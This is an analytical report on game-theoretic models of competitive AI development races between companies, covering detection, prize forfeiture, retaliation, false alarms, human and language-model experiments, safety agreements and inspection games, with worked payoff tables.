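Two safe developers split the market and each pay for safety. A safe developer with an unsafe rival gets the smaller share, unless the rival gets caught and the safe developer takes the whole market. The last row, for two unsafe developers, combines two cases. A developer that escapes detection gets half the market if its rival escapes too, and the whole market if the rival gets caught.

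Han and colleagues mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, which give these payoffs:

| *p_fo* | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 1.02 |

If *p_fo* is below about 0.43, unsafe work pays better whatever the rival does. Above about 0.58, safe work does.

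Between those values, a developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival. When the chance of detection is 0.5, a developer with a safe rival earns 1.2 by being unsafe and only 1 by being safe. With an unsafe rival, it earns 1.8 by being safe and 1.5 by being unsafe, because half the time the rival is caught and the safe developer gets the whole market. The two strategies earn the same when 60% of rivals are safe. Being unsafe earns more above that share and less below it, so moderate monitoring would leave a mix of safe and unsafe developers.

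These thresholds are high partly because safety costs each of two safe developers half its revenue in the example. If *c* were 0.1 instead of 1, the thresholds would fall to 0.18, below which unsafe work always pays better, and 0.21, above which safe work always does.

### When the prize is near

With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, *B*/*W* is 100. Two safe developers finish together and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. Each also earns 1 per round in revenue, for an average of 51 per round.

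An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, an average of 150 per round. If nobody finds out, it also earns 2.4 per round from customers, which raises the average to 152.4. If someone finds out in every round, it sells nothing during the race but still averages 150. Both averages leave out the risk of disaster. Perfect detection therefore reduces the developer's average earnings by less than 2%.

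Averaging per round makes the faster developer's advantage look larger, because it spreads its winnings over fewer rounds. In total, the unsafe developer collects 10,000 to 10,160 and each of two safe developers collects 5,100, so cutting corners roughly doubles its income rather than tripling it. Averaging per round makes more sense if the winner can move straight on to another profitable project than if only one race is worth winning.

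Detection would deter unsafe conduct here only if lost sales mattered far more relative to the prize. If there is no risk of disaster and unsafe conduct is detected in every round, a developer facing a safe rival still earns more by being unsafe unless the prize divided by the number of rounds (*B*/*W*) is below 1, a quarter of what customers spend in a round. For a prize of 10,000, the race would have to last more than 10,000 rounds.

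In their supplement, Han and colleagues make a developer that gets caught lose its sales for many later rounds, as well as for the round in which it is caught. When the prize is near, the results are exactly the same as with the shorter penalty, because neither penalty affects who wins.

### The dilemma zone

If detection has so little effect on a short race, the risk of disaster is the main thing holding developers back. The table shows a developer's average earnings per round when *p_r* is 0.6 and *p_fo* is 0.5.

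| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer safe** | 51 | 1.8 |
| **Developer unsafe** | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Two unsafe developers earn 30.6 each when they could have earned 51 each, which is the same trap that OrionAI and NovaMind were in. Raising *p_fo*, the chance of being found out, from 0 to 1 lowers the payoff from cutting corners against a safe rival only from 61 to 60.

Han and colleagues derive the limits of this zone by ignoring the round revenue, which is tiny next to the prize. Two safe developers each average *B*/2*W*. Two unsafe ones average (1 − *p_r*) × *sB*/2*W*. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if

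*p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether safe conduct spreads by imitation is a separate matter. In a large population, it does so more easily than unsafe conduct if it earns more against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and none of it against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, sooner in both cases but with the risk of disaster. Comparing the two gives

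*p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The dilemma zone lies between these limits:

1 − 1/*s* < *p_r* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For *s* = 1.5, when the probability of disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers cut corners even though they would earn more as a group by being safe. Above that range, disaster is so likely that they choose safety on their own. Below it, they cut corners and, by the model's accounting, earn more as a group by doing so.

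The chance of being found out, *p_fo*, appears in neither limit. Han, Pereira and colleagues dropped it from the model in a later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, because it made no difference in short races. They also noted that conditional safety doesn't help. A conditionally safe developer starts cutting corners as soon as it sees its rival do so, but by then it is already behind and the rival takes the prize.

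The chance of being found out, *p_fo*, drops out because Han and colleagues assumed that a developer who gets caught loses only sales, never the prize. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that detection could deter a developer close to a great prize.

### When the prize is distant

In a race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the developers earn almost all their income from sales during the race. The payoffs from a single round then decide the outcome, and working faster doesn't benefit the developers as a group because it only changes how they divide the market.

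Here, if nobody ever finds out, always-safe developers hold their own against always-unsafe ones only when the risk of disaster, *p_r*, is above 0.64. If the chance of being found out, *p_fo*, is 0.5, they do so even with no risk of disaster. Losing sales for many rounds after getting caught is now a severe penalty, and in the supplement it has the same effect as detection in every round.

Conditionally safe developers resist unsafe ones better than always-safe developers do when detection is weak, because an unsafe developer gains an advantage over them for only one round out of hundreds of thousands. When detection is strong, always-safe developers do better because they keep the whole market each time an unsafe competitor is caught.

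It is hard to say which kind of race frontier developers are in, because they sell products now and also hope for something much larger. Deterrence depends on how close the prize seems to the people making the decisions, and Han and colleagues cite surveys in which experts disagree widely about timing. A regulator that relied on lost customers to punish unsafe conduct would least deter the developers most convinced they were about to win.

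### If being caught costs the prize

Suppose instead that a developer caught at any point in the race loses the prize, perhaps because a regulator blocks its release. The calculations that follow use Han and colleagues' model but are original to this report, and they leave out the round revenue.

Let *q* be the chance of being caught over the whole race. An unsafe developer with a safe rival now wins only if it avoids both disaster and detection, so it averages (1 − *p_r*)(1 − *q*) × *sB*/*W*. If it stays safe, it averages *B*/2*W*. A population of safe developers is therefore stable, meaning that none of them gains by cheating alone, if

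(1 − *p_r*)(1 − *q*)*s* < 1/2.

With no risk of disaster and *s* = 1.5, *q* has to be above 2/3. This follows from the earlier condition for a developer that forfeits its gain, *q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). In units of *B*/*W*, cheating raises the developer's average payoff from 0.5 to 1.5, so *G* is 1, and *L* is the 0.5 it would have earned by staying safe.

A two-in-three chance of detection over 67 rounds requires only about 1.6% per round, if the chance is the same and independent in each round. In the original model, a *p_fo* of 1.6% would reduce the cheat's payoff by 0.04 per round, out of 152.4. The effect differs between the two models only because the consequences of being found out differ.

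Faster cheating is harder to deter, because it brings in more and also leaves fewer rounds in which to catch the cheat.

| Speed of unsafe work (*s*) | Rounds to finish | *q* needed | Chance needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83 | 0.58 | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 67 | 0.67 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.75 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 33 | 0.83 | 5.2% |

Forfeiture can also move an already unsafe population towards safety. In the original model, a safe developer never wins the prize from an unsafe rival, so no developer has an incentive to switch to safety first. If the prize instead passes to a safe rival when an unsafe developer is caught, safety has the higher payoff against an unsafe developer once the chance of being caught, *q*, is above about 0.54. When *q* is above 2/3, safety therefore has the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

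The figure of 1.6% understates the chance of detection needed per round, for two reasons. First, the chances of detection in successive rounds are unlikely to be independent, since a developer that has hidden something for ten rounds has probably hidden it well. Second, misconduct takes time to prove. If an investigation lasts 20 rounds, the developer can lose the prize only if its misconduct comes to light in the first 47, and the chance needed per round rises to 2.3%.

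The best estimate is that about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If unsafe conduct by AI developers were detected at the same rate, *q* would be one third, well short of 2/3. Deterring a developer would then require taking away the prize and also imposing a fine larger than the prize, which the developer might be unable to pay.

Other assumptions may make deterrence look harder than it is. If developers care about total winnings rather than winnings per round, *q* only has to exceed 1/2 to deter them. The race may also be less decisive. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, points out that they focus largely on winner-takes-all races, and that AI development need not work that way. In the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival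 by 2.5, which would raise its chance of beating one equal rival from 50% to 71%. If cutting corners gave developers such a head start and they counted total winnings, a *q* of 0.30 would be enough to deter them.

The required *q* ranges from about 0.3 to 0.67 in a two-developer race with *s* = 1.5, depending on how decisive speed is and how much developers value winning early. In every version, the penalty has to extend to the prize.

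*Mediating artificial intelligence developments* lets safe developers punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, though this also slows them down. In practice, they might report the rival to the authorities or refuse to collaborate with it. If the punishment is strong enough to halt both developers, safe conduct prevails throughout the dilemma zone. However, this result assumes that unsafe conduct is always detected, because the punisher always knows what its rival did in the previous round. The paper also warns that the same punishment can stifle innovation where the risk is low.

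Current American policy looks more like the original model. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It calls for outside auditors but sets no penalties, so better detection would not by itself make a company lose its lead. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If every company in Gan's model used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would respond by racing faster. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

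### More competitors

With more developers in the race, it becomes likelier that at least one of them cuts corners and wins. In Han and colleagues' version for *N* developers, the lower limit of the dilemma zone stays at 1 − 1/*s*, while the upper limit rises to

1 − 1/(*N* × *H_N* × *s*),

where *H_N* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. With five developers and *s* = 1.5, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 to 0.78 for two. A risk of disaster that would have kept two developers safe no longer does so.

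Forfeiture also deters less when more developers compete. A safe developer among *N* safe ones expects only 1/*N* of the prize, so it has less to lose by cheating. Replacing 1/2 with 1/*N* in the condition above, and again leaving out disaster, gives *q* > 1 − 1/(*Ns*). For five developers, *q* has to be above 0.87. That is about 3% per round, nearly twice the per-round chance required for two developers.

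Models with quite different assumptions mostly predict that more competitors mean more danger. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, but each company counts only its own share of the risk it adds. Two companies put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable, while four or five put in 95%, the most the model allows. The 50% figure for three companies is an assumption used to set up the model. The result depends partly on how risk adds up. If each new company brings its own fixed amount of risk, individual companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five companies.

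Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies moves a larger share of them to speed. When the market is large enough, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Fear of disaster does little to restrain such a company, so restraint depends more on penalties.

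*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead companies to deploy too early, but that they may also delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience. This incentive to wait should be weaker when being first is worth a great deal, as it is in the race models.

### Unequal developers

In the basic model the two developers are equally capable, so each expects half the prize if both are safe. Suppose instead that one is well ahead and would win a safe race 90% of the time, but that either could win for certain by cutting corners at *s* = 1.5. If a developer that is caught loses the prize, the leader stays safe once *q* is above 0.40, because cutting corners would risk a prize it will probably win anyway. The laggard, with a 10% chance of winning a safe race, stays safe only if *q* is above 0.93. A single inspection rate would be either too low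 to deter the laggard or higher than the leader needs. In practice a laggard may be too far behind to win even by cutting corners, which would reduce the temptation.

People seem to feel pressure to cut corners when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

Helping a weaker developer catch up can make an AI race more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When safety gets much harder as systems become more capable, which they think is probably the realistic case, narrowing the gap between two unequal developers leads both to cut corners. Cheaper computing power for the stronger developer lets it win while spending more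 on safety. If its advantage is large enough, the probability of disaster falls towards zero, but a small subsidy to one of two equal developers can raise that probability. The model assumes a fixed prize. A dominant developer that could always earn more from better performance might spend its advantage on performance instead of safety.

Developers can also differ in how many rivals they face. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled Han's race on networks in which a few "hubs" compete with many others and most developers compete with only a few. When the prize was near, unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone was less common on these networks than when everyone raced against everyone else. Making the best-connected developers always act safely reduced it further. When the prize was distant, making only the largest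 hub, one developer in a thousand, always act safely was usually enough to make the whole population safe.

This would be a cheap way to regulate, since inspectors could concentrate on a few influential companies. But the effect depends on hubs earning more because they run more races at once. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the benefit almost disappeared. The few frontier developers also compete directly with one another, so they resemble the original model more than a network of a thousand developers. The finding may apply better to the many smaller companies that copy the leaders.

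### Can less monitoring make society better off?

Han and colleagues argue that when the prize is distant and disaster is fairly unlikely, monitoring can make developers too careful. In that case, they say, less monitoring would raise social welfare, and regulators should encourage risk-taking.

Social welfare in this model is the average payoff of the developers. With no detection and no risk of disaster, two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round, and two safe ones earn 1 each. The difference is *c*, the money saved by skipping safety work. Faster innovation adds nothing to this difference, because customers spend the same amount per round however fast the developers go. If safety work were free, unsafe conduct would never produce higher social welfare than safe conduct in a long race.

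The conclusion also depends on *c*, the cost of safety. When nobody is checking and *c* is 1, unsafe conduct gives developers as a group a higher payoff as long as *p_r* is below 0.5. When *c* is 0.1, *p_r* has to be below 0.05 for this to hold.

Harm to the public can reverse the result even when safety is expensive. Suppose that *p_r* is 0.2 and nobody checks. Two unsafe developers then average 1.6 each, which is 0.6 more than if both were safe. Society is worse off if harm to other people, such as stolen data, exceeds 0.6 per developer per round, or 30% of what each developer takes in from customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed or hard to trace. Like the model above, Gan's comparison of racing with a common rule leaves out losses beyond the companies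 themselves. Later models with paid regulators include harm to the public.

Han and colleagues considered disasters that also hurt a safe rival. In a long race, this possibility led more developers to cut corners, because staying safe no longer protected them from a rival's disaster. Welfare still improved by the paper's measure, which shows that the measure has little to do with the public's welfare.

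The case for weaker monitoring also rests partly on an oddity in the payoffs. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival cuts corners in every round but the first, yet the formula assigns it no risk of disaster. This makes conditional safety look too attractive. With no detection, it prevails over unsafe conduct once *p_r* is above 0.25, although developers as a group would earn more by being unsafe until *p_r* reaches 0.5. Between these two values, the paper finds too much caution under weak monitoring. If the conditional developer bore the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 0.5, though excessive caution would still be possible at intermediate levels of detection.

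The model makes detection look more wasteful than it needs to be. When both developers are caught, neither sells anything, and the money they would have earned drops out of the total. A fine would pass that money to the public instead.

The measure also leaves out benefits to the public, such as earlier medical advances. A weaker version of the argument still holds: where unsafe conduct is unlikely to hurt anyone, strict monitoring makes developers pay for precautions that achieve little. But a regulator has to know that the risk is low to apply this argument, and a major purpose of the skipped safety work was to find out whether it is.

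## What rivals can see of one another

Competitors can also deter a developer from cutting corners. If OrionAI finds out that NovaMind has loosened its safeguards, OrionAI can loosen its own and win back the customers it lost. If NovaMind expects this, it has less to gain by cheating. In the race model, conditionally safe developers copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. The threat works only if they see the rival's move correctly and soon enough.

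### Answering in kind

Suppose that OrionAI and NovaMind play their game repeatedly and that the scores are amounts of money. In each round, each developer gets 3 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

OrionAI is conditionally safe and sees every move clearly. If NovaMind cheats for one round and then goes back to being safe, it gets 4 instead of 3 in the round when it cheats. OrionAI retaliates in the next round, so NovaMind gets 1 instead of 3. If NovaMind keeps cheating, it gets 4 once and 2 in every later round. Staying safe beats both plans as long as the chance of another round is above 50%.

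If OrionAI takes longer to notice, a NovaMind that keeps cheating gains 1 in each round before OrionAI notices and loses 1 in each round afterwards. NovaMind therefore comes out ahead if its cheating stays hidden for more than half of the remaining rounds. With a year left, OrionAI has to notice within six months to prevent NovaMind from gaining overall. Near the end, OrionAI has little time left to retaliate. If both companies know exactly when the race will end, neither will act safely in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

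When a large prize is close, a rival that responds even one round later is too late, because the developer that cheated is already ahead, as in the race model.

### Mistaken suspicion

A company cannot normally watch its rival's safety tests. It can see when the rival releases a model, but an early release is weak evidence of unsafe conduct. Suppose that 20 out of 100 developers cut corners, and 80% of those release surprisingly early. Suppose also that 30% of the safe developers release just as early because they have better engineers or more computing power. That makes 16 early releases from unsafe developers and 24 from safe ones. A rival that took every early release as proof of corner-cutting would be wrong in 60% of cases.

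One such mistake can start a long run of unsafe play. In the table, both companies are conditionally safe, and OrionAI makes a single mistake in round 1.

| Round | OrionAI | NovaMind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | OrionAI wrongly concludes that NovaMind was unsafe |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | OrionAI retaliates |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | NovaMind answers round 2, in which it was safe itself |
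| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | OrionAI answers round 3 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | NovaMind answers round 4 |

The companies keep taking turns being unsafe, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. If OrionAI repeats its mistake in round 4, both are unsafe from round 5 onwards. They stay unsafe as long as they see each other accurately, because each sees that the other is unsafe. Even rare errors can do damage. If each company has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, there is an 87% chance of at least one in 100 rounds.

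Let *q* be the chance that a developer notices an unsafe round in time to answer it, and *f* the chance that it takes a safe round for an unsafe one. By being unsafe for one round, a company gains 1 and raises the chance of retaliation from *f* to *q*. Retaliation costs it 2, so the threat deters only if

*q* − *f* > 1/2.

This is the earlier condition for deterrence with false alarms, (*q* − *f*)*L* > *G*, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2.

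The same two probabilities, *f* and *q*, determine how often companies act unsafely when both follow the rule. A safe move is followed by an unsafe response with probability *f*, and an unsafe move by a safe response with probability 1 − *q*. In the long run, switches in each direction are equally common, so the share of unsafe moves is *f*/(*f* + 1 − *q*).

The table also includes a more forgiving rule, under which a company overlooks one apparent breach in three.

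| *q* | *f* | Unsafe moves, strict rule | Unsafe moves, forgiving rule | Which rule deters cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.05 | 7% | 4% | Neither |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 14% | 6% | Strict only |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 60% | 30% | Neither |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% | 8% | Both |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50% | 2% | Both |

If rivals noticed unsafe conduct only as often as corporate fraud comes to light, about a third of the time, retaliation would not deter it. Retaliating against every early release, with *q* at 0.80 and *f* at 0.30, would not deter it either, and would leave two well-meaning companies unsafe most of the time. Under the strict rule of always retaliating, detecting more real breaches also prolongs feuds, because fewer unsafe moves go unanswered. Forgiveness ends most feuds quickly, but it works only if a company can observe its rival well. When *q* is 0.70, forgiving a third of breaches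 makes cheating worthwhile.

Experiments with people support the same conclusion. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that unintended errors reduced cooperation when a partner always copied the other's last move. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had people play a repeated game like OrionAI's in which the computer sometimes changed their moves. Where cooperation could be sustained, the successful players tended not to retaliate after a first offence, and many forgave later ones. Another team replicated the study successfully, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments.

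In these experiments, though, the errors were in the players' actual moves. A false alarm is harder to correct. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* recommends contrition among players who are used to errors, meaning that a player who offends by accident accepts the retaliation and doesn't hit back. A falsely accused developer has no offence to be contrite about, and its accuser believes the retaliation was fair. They would have to compare evidence to find the mistake, and that may mean showing a competitor confidential records.

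### People in an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the race model on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half. They also earned a small amount each round, set by the race model's payoffs with no detection. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

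A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves the winner had made, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, putting them on public record before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's taste for gambling to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

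The researchers added the 10% group after people had not behaved as the model predicted. This group chose the unsafe move 64% of the time. The difference was barely significant, and it lost significance in a regression that controlled for traits such as nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Making one unsafe move earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how people would respond if one unsafe act could be disastrous.

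After rejecting both hypotheses, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest result in their main regression, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, was that players were more likely to be unsafe if their rival's last move had been unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. Part of this may reflect differences between pairs, since some played more aggressively than others. In a separate analysis that allowed for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the link was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

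The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. But this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis included the player's first move of the game, and then only narrowly (*p* = 0.048). When a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds of another unsafe move were higher if the player was ahead. None of these patterns was a preregistered prediction, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

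The experiment varied the risk of disaster, not the chance of detection, so it bears on detection only indirectly. After every round, each player saw the rival's move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, without delay or error. Players who saw unsafe play tended to respond with unsafe play of their own, so a false alarm might spread. This is untested, but an experimenter could test it by showing some players their rival's moves late or occasionally wrong.

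The experiment also does not show that copying a rival's unsafe choice deters anyone. A player who copied an unsafe rival earned more that round and stopped the rival from pulling further ahead, so players may have copied to protect their own position.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with the people in the experiment. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

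GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human players, but it chose its moves differently. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next move and measured how much each piece of information contributed. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Two players can therefore cut corners at similar rates even if one responds much less to its rival. If the same is true of companies, a developer's record of unsafe conduct would not show whether it would act more safely if a rival did.

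The figure for the rival's last move can also be high when that move had no influence. Claude Opus 5 scored 43%, but it was unsafe in almost every decision at low risk and almost none at high risk. Both copies of the model in a race did the same thing, so the rival's last move predicted the model's decision without influencing it.

It is also uncertain whether the models understood the game. In a comprehension test, a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Unsafe play also rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when the researchers told models to be very fond of risk instead of very cautious.

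The game leaves out a real company's employees, lawyers, regulators and reputation. The study can show how particular models respond to particular prompts, but not how often an AI company would cut corners or whether it would notice a rival doing so. It also gives good reason not to use these models as stand-ins for people in research on AI races.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed in *Racing to the Precipice* that it can be dangerous for rivals to know as much as possible about one another, even though mistaken suspicion does so much harm. In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project then succeeds with probability equal to that team's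 level of safety, and otherwise ends in disaster.

Take two teams, with *µ* = 2, that regard a rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster. The formulas give these risks:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 0.33 |
| Both capabilities | 0.42 |

If neither team knows anything, both choose full safety and each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55%, but if it won, it would succeed only 90% of the time. Its chance of success would therefore fall slightly, to 49%.

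A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If both teams' capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between them. A leader ahead by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level its rival could overtake it by dropping every precaution. The probability of disaster is then 80%. A leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

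In this model, the safest case is always the one in which teams know nothing. Private knowledge is sometimes safer than public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer if the teams care less about losing and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

Whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities also depends on how much luck affects who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, so two teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong incentive to cut corners. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a military technology, where the weaker side sometimes wins. It finds that making both sides' capabilities public is less dangerous than keeping them private, unless a small lead almost decides the race. Some rivals learn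 that they are close and compete harder, but others learn that they are far apart and relax. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, similarly finds that a laggard with low capability avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Frontier developers already know much about one another's capabilities because they can use each other's released products. If a small lead is very valuable, as in the basic race model, Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies to what remains secret, such as the strength of unreleased models.

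None of these results concerns knowledge of a rival's safety work. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams learn each other's capability but never observe each other's safety, and they choose only once, so no team can respond to another's conduct. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts expect openness about safety measures to be beneficial, but say that openness about source code, science and capabilities could intensify competition.

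A company that sees only a rival's capability may draw the wrong conclusion about its conduct. Evidence of safety work could correct this, but it often reveals capability too. A full report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon shows that the developer ran the test, but also how much the model knows about biology. Confirming that the developer ran the test properly, without giving the score, would show rivals how it behaved while revealing little about its progress. But secrecy about capability also makes trust and agreement harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

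### Agreements with a penalty for breach

Cutting one's own corners is a poor way to punish a rival, because it puts more people at risk. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* lists other ways, such as refusing to share knowledge with an unsafe developer or damaging its reputation so that it struggles to recruit. (It also mentions cyberattacks, which would create dangers of their own.)

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers can first promise each other to work safely. The agreement holds only if both accept. A developer that breaks its promise can face punishment that slows it down, but one that never promised can work unsafely without being punished.

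In the model, a developer gains no advantage by refusing to sign an agreement, because a rival that was willing to sign then works unsafely too. With a 60% risk of disaster and the race model's usual numbers, two developers that keep an agreement average 51 per round each, before any cost of making it, while two that work unsafely average about 31. A developer that refuses therefore gets about 31 whether its rival also refuses or was willing to sign. Signatories do better with one another, so other developers copy them.

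If the risk of disaster is only 10%, two unsafe developers average 69 and most stay outside the agreement. Han and colleagues see this as an advantage over punishing all unsafe work, which can suppress useful risk-taking. As before, their measure of benefit excludes harm to the public.

The agreement also needs a way to deal with developers that sign and then cheat. In one version of the model, punishment reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher can still win. In another version, the punisher's speed falls to zero while the cheat continues at 0.5, and some cheats survive in the population. Punishment by an institution avoids this problem because the institution isn't in the race and has no speed to lose.

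All these versions assume that the punisher discovers a breach after one round and never accuses a safe developer. The timing of discovery can decide who wins. Suppose the race takes 100 steps and punishment, once it begins, lasts until the end. With the punishment that slows the punisher less, the honest developer can still win if it discovers the breach within 36 rounds, roughly the first half of the 67 rounds an undiscovered cheat would need to finish. After that, the cheat's lead is too large. If the punishment slowed the cheat only to one step per round, the honest developer would lose even if it discovered the breach after one round.

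False alarms would be worse here than in the exchange between OrionAI and NovaMind. A safe developer has a speed of 1, so a punishment that reduced its speed by 1 would stop it completely, while its accuser continued at 0.7 and won the prize. A dishonest developer could win by making a false accusation, and a careful one might refuse to sign for fear of being falsely accused. The White House Accord avoids this danger only because it sets no penalties. An agreement that punished breaches would need someone other than a competitor to decide whether a breach had occurred.

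## How often to inspect, and how to pay the inspectors

If competitors can't check one another, an outsider such as a government inspector or a private auditor has to do it. But inspectors respond to incentives too. An inspector who expects to find nothing may stop looking, and a developer that expects this may cut corners.

### The inspection game

In the simplest model, a developer decides in each period whether to cut corners, and an inspector decides whether to visit, without either knowing the other's choice. Cutting corners gains the developer *G* = 10. A developer that is caught forfeits this gain and also loses *L* = 40. A visit catches corner-cutting with probability *d* = 0.5. Each visit costs the inspector *k* = 1, and a catch is worth *V* = 10 to the inspector in bonuses, promotion or professional pride.

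Each cell in the table gives the developer's average payoff, then the inspector's.

| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer unsafe** | −15, 4 | 10, 0 |
| **Developer safe** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Any pair of fixed choices gives either the inspector or the developer a reason to change. If the inspector never visits, the developer cuts corners, which makes a visit worthwhile. If the inspector always visits, the developer stays safe, and the visits waste money. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

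The developer is indifferent when the average gain from cutting corners is zero, which happens at an inspection rate of

*i* = *G*/(*d*(*G* + *L*)) = 10/(0.5 × 50) = 0.4.

This is the earlier condition for a developer that forfeits its gain, with *q* written as *i* × *d*. The inspector is indifferent when the average value of a visit equals its cost, which happens when the developer cuts corners with probability

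*k*/(*dV*) = 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2.

So the inspector visits in 40% of periods, and the developer cuts corners in 20%.

### Why a heavier penalty can leave violations unchanged

Suppose the government raises *L* from 40 to 90. The inspection rate falls to 10/(0.5 × 100), or 0.2, and the developer still cuts corners 20% of the time.

At the old inspection rate, the heavier penalty would have deterred the developer from cutting corners. But the inspector would then have found almost nothing and made fewer visits, until cutting corners was tempting again. Violations settle at the level where a visit is just worth its cost, which depends on *k*, *d* and *V* but not on the penalty.

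The next table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Violations caught per 100 periods | Violations missed per 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4 | 16 |
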